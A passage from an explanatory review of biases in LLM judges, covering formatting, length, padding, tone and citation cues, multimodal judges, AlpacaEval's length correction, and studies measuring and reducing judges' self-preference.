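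Soumik tested whether formatting affects judges' verdicts, using 50 questions on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content once in plain prose and once in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The style bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so a judge that chose Markdown 88% of the time and prose 12% would score +0.76.

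To test the effect of length, Soumik used 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, and expanded versions, averaging 178 words, that were supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. A positive score means the judge preferred the longer text. As a control, Soumik cut each of 25 thorough answers to about 40% of its length, so that the longer version really was more complete.

| Judge | Style bias | Verbosity bias | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
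|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Style bias was the largest bias for four of the five judges if we go by these numbers, and for Llama it was about as large as verbosity bias. (The paper claims that style bias was larger for every model, but its own figures for Llama are 0.40 and 0.44.)

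Models might prefer Markdown simply because formatted text is easier to read. To check, two people, one of them Soumik, chose between the Markdown and plain versions of 30 answers. They picked Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. The human sample is very small, and the two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. Still, the results suggest that readers have no strong shared preference, while the Gemini models almost always chose Markdown. With a Gemini model as judge, a model that uses Markdown could therefore beat an equally good model that writes plain prose in nearly every comparison.

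The bias also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose Markdown every time in mathematics, but for creative writing Claude had no preference on average and GPT-4o preferred prose. Some of the preference for lists and headings in technical answers may be reasonable, since they can make a long calculation easier to follow. They help less in creative writing, and the judges' preferences seem to reflect this.

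The results for length are less clear. Claude's score of −0.12 is a difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance, but the scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large for that. The control shows that every judge can prefer a longer answer when it is more complete. A judge that always picked the longer text would also score 100% on it, so the control can't rule out that length alone explains what Llama and the Gemini models did. The control is more informative about Claude, which didn't favour the longer text when the extra words were filler but always did when they had substance.

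### Padding, tone and other cues

Earlier judges mostly preferred long answers, and Saito and colleagues reported in 2023 that this preference was stronger in judges than in people. By 2026 the preference seems to have reversed in some tests, but the most widely used test of such biases was not designed to detect this reversal.

That test comes from CALM, a collection of twelve judge biases that Ye and colleagues published in 2025. It starts from a pair of answers, one known to be better, and adds a cue that should not change the verdict, such as padding, an invented citation or a claim that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. CALM adds padding to the worse answer, so a judge that likes padding will make more mistakes, while one that dislikes it will appear robust.

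Lukassen and colleagues therefore also put padding and citations on the better answer. They shuffled the order of the answers too, because CALM's data always shows the better one first, so a judge that prefers the first answer would look accurate. They tested nine of the twelve biases and left out the three, including self-preference, that concern a judge's own reasoning or its own answers.

The experiments compared seven LLM judges with eight typed decision models. A typed decision model gives a probability for each allowed answer, such as 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and writes no text. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed because of the cue, corrected for chance. For broken reasoning, where the verdict ought to change, it shows the share of cases the judge missed, also corrected for chance.

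| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 LLM judges | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 | 0–10 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 | 2–14 |
| Emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 | 8–18 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 | 8–38 |
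| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 | 3–27 |
| Strong model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1–6 | 2–21 |
| Broken reasoning missed | 35 | 1 | 2–10 | 1–12 |

The two rows on padding show why its placement matters. On CALM's version of the test, the 2026 judges would show almost no bias from padding. But when the padding was on the better answer, their typical accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy instead rose from 86% to 95%, because it favored padding and the padding was on the right answer.

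It is debatable whether judges are wrong to mark down padded answers. In this part of CALM, both answers reach the correct result, and the worse one is only less clear. One example works out the price of a pen in slang, with phrases such as "boom, you got the mag price". A reader might prefer a short answer like that to a padded one in better English. It is also debatable whether judges are wrong to mark down emotional answers. Emotional tone had the largest effect of all, lowering the typical 2026 judge's accuracy from 97% to 30% when it was added to the better answer. However, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may also have made them less clear. Marking down an answer with an invented citation may be sound judgment too. Lukassen and colleagues point out that settling these questions would require human judgments of the same answers and tests with real citations.

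The typed decision models were much more sensitive to order and to claimed majorities than the 2026 LLM judges. Perplexity Decider and Clef are both based on Qwen3.8-27B, but a claimed majority changed 26% of Perplexity Decider's verdicts and 27% of Clef's, compared with 6% of Qwen's. So fine-tuning a judge, or asking it for a probability instead of an explanation, can make it more biased. However, a typical 2026 LLM judge cost 37 times as much as these models.

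The models' probabilities also support the finding about close pairs. In most of the tests, a cue reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A low probability is therefore a useful warning sign. However, tone and citations on the better answer overturned even confident verdicts.

The two kinds of judge also tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges and tests, the effects of individual prompts on the two groups correlated at 0.95. A second judge may therefore make the same errors as the first.

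### Judges that see images

A judge can also be stable because it ignores something important. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested for this with 26 models that take images as well as text. They used 1,804 samples, most of them with a question, an image and an answer, which the judge scored from 1 to 10. Then they removed or replaced something the judge needed, such as the image, and checked whether the score fell. If it fell from $y$ to $\hat{y}$, the sensitivity for that sample was

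$$\frac{y - \hat{y}}{y - 1},$$

which is the fall as a share of the largest possible fall. An answer that drops from 9 to 3 gives 6/8, or 0.75, and a score that stays the same or rises gives 0.

| Change | Average of all judges | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image instead of the real one | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Question removed | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Both of these | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
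| Unrelated image | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Unrelated question | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

GPT-5.1 hardly lowered its scores when it could see neither the question nor the image, so it must have graded many answers largely on how they read. Yet it easily noticed an unrelated question. Judges in general were better at spotting a contradiction than at noticing that something was missing. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

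Lee, Park and Im let three of the judges abstain, since it may seem unfair to demand a score when there is nothing to score. The judges abstained on 7% to 26% of the samples, and the overall results on the rest were only slightly lower than before.

Four other tests made changes that should not affect the score. When the researchers altered the image without changing its meaning, the average stability was 0.84 out of 1. For an answer that first scored 8, that is a shift of about 1.2 points. They also had five of the models repeat the older tests on pairs of answers. The effect of order varied widely between judges, and a wordier version of the same answer swayed them more than swapping the order did.

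### What swapping and better prompts can fix

Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt. The others were swapping the order of the answers and counting disagreements as ties, adding a rubric, asking for step-by-step reasoning, providing a reference answer, taking three votes from one model, using a panel of different models, and combining strategies in two ways. The cheaper combination put the rubric and the request for step-by-step reasoning in one prompt and ran it with the answers in both orders.

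Soumik checked the verdicts against human votes on MT-Bench and against the labels of LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks more attractive. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for four of the strategies:

| | MT-Bench: plain | Swap | Step by step | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Swap | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
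| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

Swapping the order of the answers helped every judge a little on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar. Much of this comes from how the two benchmarks treat ties. On MT-Bench, 24% of the human labels are ties, but with the plain prompt most of the judges called a tie on only 3% or 4% of pairs. Swapping turned their contradictory verdicts into ties, and some of these matched the human label. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie counts as a mistake, while a single verdict from a judge that is right in only one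 order has an even chance of being right. Swapping is still the right choice for comparing models, as long as a tie counts as half a win for each.

For typed decision models, Lukassen and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the two answer orders, which avoids forced ties. This removes position bias by construction but doubles the computation. Accuracy changed by −0.2 to +3.8 points, so removing the bias didn't make the models much better at recognising the better answer.

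Telling a judge to ignore a feature does not always work. Every prompt in that study told the judge to disregard the order and length of the answers, but order still strongly affected the older LLM judges and the typed models, and padding still affected the 2026 LLM judges. Asking for more careful reasoning works better for some biases. In Soumik's tests, step-by-step instructions lowered Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, though both judges still strongly preferred Markdown. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same format before judging them, which would remove the bias but also hide any formatting that helps the reader.

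Lee, Park and Im tried a prompt that made judges that see images inspect the question, the image and the answer separately before scoring. It raised the overall reliability score of Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.66 to 0.73 and that of GPT-5 mini from 0.61 to 0.65, but hardly helped LLaVA-Critic-7B, which was trained specifically as a judge. A simpler instruction to check all three made LLaVA-Critic worse.

The combined strategy gave the largest gains on MT-Bench, 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both remain significant after a correction for 20 comparisons. With this strategy, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs about a tenth of a cent per verdict, led Claude by only 1.5 points, well within the margin of error. It is therefore safer to say that it did about as well as Claude than that it can beat much more expensive judges, which is Soumik's main practical conclusion.

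These gains came even though some of the biases grew. With the combined strategy, Claude's style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Verbosity bias, the preference for long answers, rose for four of the five judges. GPT-4o's, for instance, went from −0.04 to +0.28. The prompt may have improved other parts of the judges' judgment, or the people they were compared with may have liked long answers too. In either case, better agreement with people is not evidence that a bias has gone away.

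### Correcting for length afterwards

Researchers can remove the effect of length statistically, without changing the judge or its verdicts. The best-known example is the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. In the original AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate. Developers could raise this score just by making their models give longer answers.

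Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. It predicts the probability that model $m$ beats the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. The rest has three parts:

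- $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the difference in general quality between the model and the baseline.
- $\phi \tanh((\ell_m - \ell_b)/s)$ is the effect of length. It depends on the difference between the two answers' lengths, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of such differences. The tanh function levels off, so going from very long to extremely long adds little. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length sways the verdicts.
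- $(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$ allows for the difficulty of the instruction, $\gamma_x$, because a hard instruction may affect one model more than the other.

The corrected score is the average of the predicted probabilities over all the instructions, with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline but its answers are one standard deviation longer, and $\phi$ is 1. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76. On an instruction of average difficulty ($\gamma_x = 0$), the predicted win rate is $\sigma(0.76)$, or 68%. Removing the length term changes the predicted win rate to $\sigma(0)$, or 50%.

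The correction made the benchmark harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 23% to 64%, while its corrected rate ranged only from 42% to 52%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

The method also has an advantage over a fixed penalty for long answers, because it estimates $\phi$ from the verdicts. If a newer judge marks down padded answers, $\phi$ can be negative, and the correction then raises the scores of wordy models, whereas a penalty designed for the judges of 2023 would lower them further.

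But longer answers are sometimes better. Suppose a user asks about chest pain, and one model lists the warning signs while the other only suggests seeing a doctor. The first answer is longer because it contains more of what the user needs. The regression includes the number of characters and the verdict, but not the reason for the extra length. If a model tends to win on the questions where it has more to say, part of its real advantage ends up in the length term, and setting that term to zero removes it. In Soumik's two sets of pairs, ignoring length would be right for the answers with added filler and wrong for the ones cut to 40%, but a regression on length alone treats both the same way.

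The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena suggests that, across the models of the time, the correction removed more bias than real differences in quality, but it doesn't show that this holds for any particular model. A developer could check by having people, ideally ones who don't prefer long answers, read a sample of the longer answers and mark whether the extra text is useful.

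## Measurements of self-preference

To measure self-preference, researchers first have to work out how often a judge should vote for its own answers. If GPT-4 prefers its own answer to one from LLaMA-13B, the most likely explanation is that GPT-4's answer is better. Researchers can test for a bias toward headings or padding by adding them to an answer and changing nothing else, but they can't change authorship alone, because answers from different models also differ in content, style and quality.

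### Bias and merit in one formula

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on many questions, and an answer key settles which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define bias as the share of votes that the judge gives itself minus the share it deserves, and split it into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\,U - \text{Acc}\,(1-E)$$

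- $\text{Acc}$ is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is the better one.
- $U$ is unearned self-preference, the average probability that the judge votes for itself when its answer is worse.
- $E$ is earned self-preference, the same probability when its answer is better.

For example, a judge might have the better answer on 70% of questions, voting for itself on 90% of those (an earned rate of 0.9) and on 50% of the rest (an unearned rate of 0.5). The first term is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the second is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the bias is 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08. This is the difference between the 78% of questions on which the judge votes for itself and the 70% on which its answer is better.

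This is the score-error formula from the theory section in a new setting, and it has the same weakness, since its two terms can cancel. If the earned rate fell to 0.79, the bias would be almost zero, even though the judge would still give itself half of the questions it should lose.

The bias also depends on how good the judge's answers are. A judge that decides by coin toss has $U = E = 0.5$. Its bias is +0.20 if its answer is better on 30% of questions and −0.20 if its answer is better on 70%, even though it votes at random in both cases. Researchers therefore mostly look at $U$ alone. But the coin-tossing judge has a $U$ of 0.5, so a high unearned rate does not prove self-preference either and has to be compared with a baseline.

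### Questions with an answer key

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on tasks with checkable answers: 500 competition mathematics problems, 1,000 MMLU questions and a set of short programming tasks. (This is a different team from the one that tested judges on Chinese law.) Each of eleven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models and judged every pair in both orders.

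Models that did the tasks well also judged well. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its accuracy as a judge was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 in programming. Better models also voted for themselves more often, mostly with good reason:

| Judge | Task | Votes for itself, all questions | Correct when it votes for itself | Votes for itself when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
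| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 55% | 97% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 53% | 84% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 38% | 97% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 58% | 89% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 8% | 52% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 5% | 33% | 30% |

The last two columns cover only questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right. In mathematics, when Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer, that answer was nearly always the right one. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Across the 11 judges, this rate tended to rise with accuracy, clearly in mathematics and on MMLU but only weakly in programming.

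The 86% is less reliable than it looks. It is the average of seven rates, one for each rival, and five of them are exactly 100%. Those five come from weaker rivals such as Llama 3.2 1B, and there are few problems that a 72-billion-parameter model gets wrong and a 1-billion-parameter model gets right. The rate was 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, they had only 20 wrong answers for this judge in mathematics.

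A judge may also have a high unearned rate because it cannot answer the questions correctly itself. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o was a poor judge of questions it could not answer, whoever had written the responses. A judge that calculates $295 for the bookshop order will prefer any response that gives $295, including its own. To demonstrate self-preference, a researcher has to show that the judge would have favored the same mistake less if another model had made it.

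### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Roytburg and colleagues compare a judge's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for other models' wrong answers. Suppose the judge answers $295 and a rival correctly answers $280. The researchers record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the rival's. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and record the probability that the judge votes for that one over the same rival. If the probabilities are 60% and 55%, the older method counts the full 60% as unearned self-preference, while the new one counts only the 5-point difference. If several other models got the question wrong, the researchers average the second probability over their answers.

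They applied this control to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in total. They estimated that only 10.4% of the previously measured self-preference exceeded the control. In 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task in their main results table, self-preference still exceeded the control by a statistically significant amount.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Surplus over the control |
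|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | +6.5 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The 10.4% matches the plain average of the table's rows without the news summaries. In that average, judges with a negative surplus offset those with a positive one, so it is not a good estimate of the share that remains for a typical large judge. For Qwen2.5 72B, 31% to 40% of the original figure remained on each of its three tasks.

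The control relies on the substitute answer being about as bad as the judge's own. But one wrong answer can be much more convincing than another, and one losing summary can be much better than another. Such differences in quality could explain the odd results for news summaries. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and GPT-4 may have preferred their losing summaries because they were better than its own.

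In one check for this, the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning differed. Llama 3.3 70B and the two largest Qwen models still favoured their own version, by roughly 8 to 13 points on average over mathematics, MMLU and programming, while the other eight judges showed no surplus. This is good evidence that some large judges prefer their own text. In another check, the researchers excluded substitutes from the judge's own developer, in case family preference had made the control too generous, and the results barely changed.

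Most of these judges date from 2023 and 2024. On open-ended tasks, other models also decided which answer was worse. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 voted on the answers for translation, truthfulness and general instructions, and each pair agreed with a kappa of only 0.60 to 0.68.

### Answers with equal scores

A researcher can also look for equally good answers instead of matching mistakes. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 questions from AlpacaEval. Two gold judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

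Each model then judged its own answers against equal answers from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, they showed it pairs of equal answers from other models, designated one answer in each pair in advance, and counted how often the model picked that answer both times. Self-preference is the first rate minus the second. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat, for example, picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference is +0.307.

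| Judge | Picked itself both times | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Seven of the 20 failed a basic test of judging, so their results mean little. They picked the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the two answers' scores differed by at least 2.5 points, and four of them did hardly better than chance. Of the 13 that passed, six favoured their own answers, five favoured others' and two showed no clear preference.

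Subtracting the baseline corrects for judges that change their verdict with the order of the answers. It does not cancel a general preference for a style or for length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose the judge sees outside answers X and Y in both orders and picks X both times. By the paper's definition, that pair enters the baseline twice, as a success when X is the designated answer and as a failure when Y is. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever it prefers. A judge that likes long lists, and also writes them, would get a positive score even if it treated an identical answer from another model the same way.

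The scores that define equal quality are also rough. The two gold judges differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, which is twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Averaging their scores helps, and the main conclusions held for margins from 0 to 0.75. Three human experts also sorted 1,000 answers, chosen to include many close cases, into groups of equal quality. They agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

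Errors that both gold judges share would be harder to notice. If both overrated Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, Claude was right to prefer other models' answers, and its score of −0.229 reflects good judgment. A similar doubt applies to Google's two Gemma models, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro helped decide which answers were as good as theirs.

### The same answer, ranked by other judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models, using medical questions. Eight models answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a clinical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which it saw in random order and without the names of the models that wrote them. The main measure of bias is the average rank the other seven models gave an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the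 others rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +3 places.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The first two columns of figures below follow from the study's published win rates and biases:

| Judge | Place from the other seven | Place from itself | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
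| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

Because every judge ranks the same answer, writing well doesn't by itself raise a model's measured bias. Ansari and colleagues conclude that the size of the bias doesn't follow the quality of the answers, noting that Claude Opus 5, the best writer, had only the fourth-largest bias. But better writers have less room to show bias on this measure, because an answer that the other judges already rank second can rise by only one place. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first almost every time, so its bias was close to the largest it could have had.

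Other ways of measuring the same verdicts gave different results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A judge that scores every model strictly can give its own answers low scores and still rank them near the top. A simple win rate would miss the self-preference of Qwen3.8 27B, which ranked its own answers above only 19% of the others, but still placed them slightly higher than the other judges did.

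In a second experiment, the same models played the doctor in 200 consultations with a simulated patient. The average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and did not clearly depend on conversation length.

Nobody knows yet which rankings are right, because the study's physician review is unfinished. The other seven judges may have been right to place GPT-5.6 Sol's answers near the middle, or Sol may have recognised correct medical details that they missed. A model that favours a certain drug as the first choice will favour it both when answering and when judging, so part of the bias may come from applying the same medical views twice. The control with another model's mistake would remove some of this effect, but it needs an answer key.

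### Why the results diverge

The studies give very different impressions of how serious self-preference is, partly because each compares the judge's vote for itself with something else.

| Study | Vote for itself compared with | Who decides on quality | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The correct verdict | Answer keys and program tests | 11 open models from 2024 |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Its vote for another model's worse answer | Answer keys, tests and other models | Mostly models from 2023 and 2024 |
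| Yang and colleagues | Its votes between other models' equal answers | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 models, many from 2025 |
| Ansari and colleagues | Other judges' rankings of the same answer | The other judges | 8 models in use in 2026 |

Even for the same model, measured self-preference can be positive in one study and negative in another. Roytburg and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own mistakes by 23 points on MMLU, while Yang and colleagues measured a score of −0.151. These results come from different tasks, and the first study also found a slightly negative value for the model in mathematics. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, both studies used questions from AlpacaEval, but the first found a surplus of 6.8 points and the second a score of −0.060.

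At least two differences in method could explain this. Roytburg and colleagues used only questions where the judge's answer had lost to its rival, and they used the exact probabilities of the votes. Yang and colleagues used answers with equal scores and counted only verdicts that stayed the same in both orders. By their baseline, Llama 3.1 8B was consistent on about 16% of pairs, so its score is based on a small and possibly unusual share of its verdicts.

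The two groups also used different gold judges. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 may rate Llama's answers lower than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do. If so, the same vote by Llama for its own answer could count as bias in the first study and as a fair choice in the second. The Claude results are harder to compare because the model versions, questions and format all differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred other models' answers in Yang and colleagues' study, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 preferred their own in the medical study.

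Measurements of self-preference also depend on whose writing the judge's own is compared with. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models favour résumés they wrote over ones that people wrote. Whatever its cause, this preference would be unfair to applicants who write their own résumés if employers screen with one of these models. But a comparison with human text can't distinguish a preference for the judge's own writing from a preference for model writing in general. Ansari and colleagues cite research in which clinical judges favoured machine-written answers over human ones, mostly because of their length and wording. To separate the two preferences, a researcher would have the judge compare the human résumé with one from another model and check whether the human résumé loses by as much.

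### Are more capable judges more biased?

The best evidence that they are comes from models of different sizes in one family. On MMLU, the surplus that Roytburg and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5 rose with every step in size:

| Size of Qwen2.5 | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus on MMLU (points) | 2.8 | 10.3 | 12.9 | 17.1 | 19.3 |

On AlpacaEval, the surplus was about zero or slightly negative for the three smallest models and rose from 4.9 to 11.9 points between 7B and 32B. The pattern was less regular in mathematics and programming, but the 72B model had the largest surplus in both. Since these figures subtract the judge's votes for other models' mistakes, they are stronger evidence than the rising rates that Chen and colleagues found.

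Part of this trend may only reflect how poorly the small models judge. A judge can't prefer its own answers unless it responds to differences between answers. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B chose the same answer in both orders for about 1% of the outside pairs, which makes it useless as a judge even though its self-preference was −0.001.

A link between model strength and self-preference is hard to find across developers. Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that stronger models often have larger self-preference, but their plot of answer quality against self-preference shows no clear correlation. DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote some of the best answers and was nearly neutral, while its successor V3.2 strongly favoured itself. The medical study's results are also mixed. The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers and had fairly small biases, which fits the claim, but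 Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote much better answers and had biases about the same size as the larger Qwen model's.

The claim has decent support within the Qwen2.5 family but little as a general rule. The judge's developer seems to matter at least as much as its capability.

A higher unearned rate also doesn't necessarily mean more wrong verdicts, because a capable model makes fewer mistakes that it could wrongly vote for. In the formula, a judge wrongly votes for itself in a share $(1-\text{Acc})\,U$ of all comparisons. For a weak judge with $\text{Acc} = 0.4$ and $U = 0.4$, this share is 24%. For a strong judge with $\text{Acc} = 0.9$ and $U = 0.8$, it is only 8%, although the strong judge is twice as likely to vote for any particular mistake it makes. This advantage shrinks when the rival is just as good. With $\text{Acc} = 0.5$, the strong judge would wrongly vote for itself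 in 40% of comparisons. This matters because people most want a judge to settle close contests between leading models.

### Remedies

The most natural remedy is to have the judge reason before it votes. In the mathematics experiment of Chen and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate at which Qwen2.5 7B chose its own wrong answers from 57% to 19%, and the rate for Llama 3.3 70B from 34% to 21%. Versions of these models trained to reason at length went lower still, to 17% and 18%. (Those versions also wrote different answers of their own, so they were not judging the same mistakes.)

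But a judge that reasons gets better at mathematics, so it will reject other models' mistakes more often as well as its own. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control for five judges on three tasks. The surplus fell in 11 of the 15 cases and rose in four, three of them in mathematics. Qwen2.5 14B's surplus in mathematics rose from −2.8 to +18.4 points, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 23.3 to 9.7 on MMLU. The comparison is rough because the tests with reasoning used many more wrong answers than those without. Yang and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning sometimes left self-preference slightly higher. Reasoning probably makes judges more accurate without reliably making them more impartial.

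Yang and colleagues had more success with a prompt that splits the comparison into five choices. The judge picks the better of the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decides. The idea is that a familiar style can sway one overall impression more easily than five specific choices. They tested the prompt on four models with strong self-preference, and it reduced the bias in all four, by 31.5% on average. The judges still recognised clearly better answers about as well as before.

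Much of that average comes from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%, so the other three models improved by only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the average. Even LongCat-Flash-Chat still scored about 0.09, just above the paper's limit of 0.08 for an objective judge. The researchers chose the four models because their bias was high, so the prompt's effect on a judge like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which favours other models' answers, is unknown.

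Explicit criteria do not remove self-preference by themselves. The medical judges scored the answers on five criteria before ranking them, and when Ansari and colleagues removed the criteria for a sample of 100 questions, the average bias barely changed, from 1.22 places to 1.26. They also cite *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which found that judges favoured their own output even on yes-or-no criteria meant to be objective.

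A simpler remedy is to exclude a model's verdicts on its own answers. In the medical study, this would move GPT-5.6 Sol from fourth place to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5. The change is small because Sol was only one of eight judges. If Sol were the only judge, its answers would have an average rank of 1.7 instead of 4.7. Excluding these verdicts doesn't remove a judge's preference for other models from the same developer. Judges ranked answers from their own developer's models 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, but that figure includes their verdicts on their own answers, so it doesn't show how much they favour the developer's other models.

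## Experiments on the causes of self-preference

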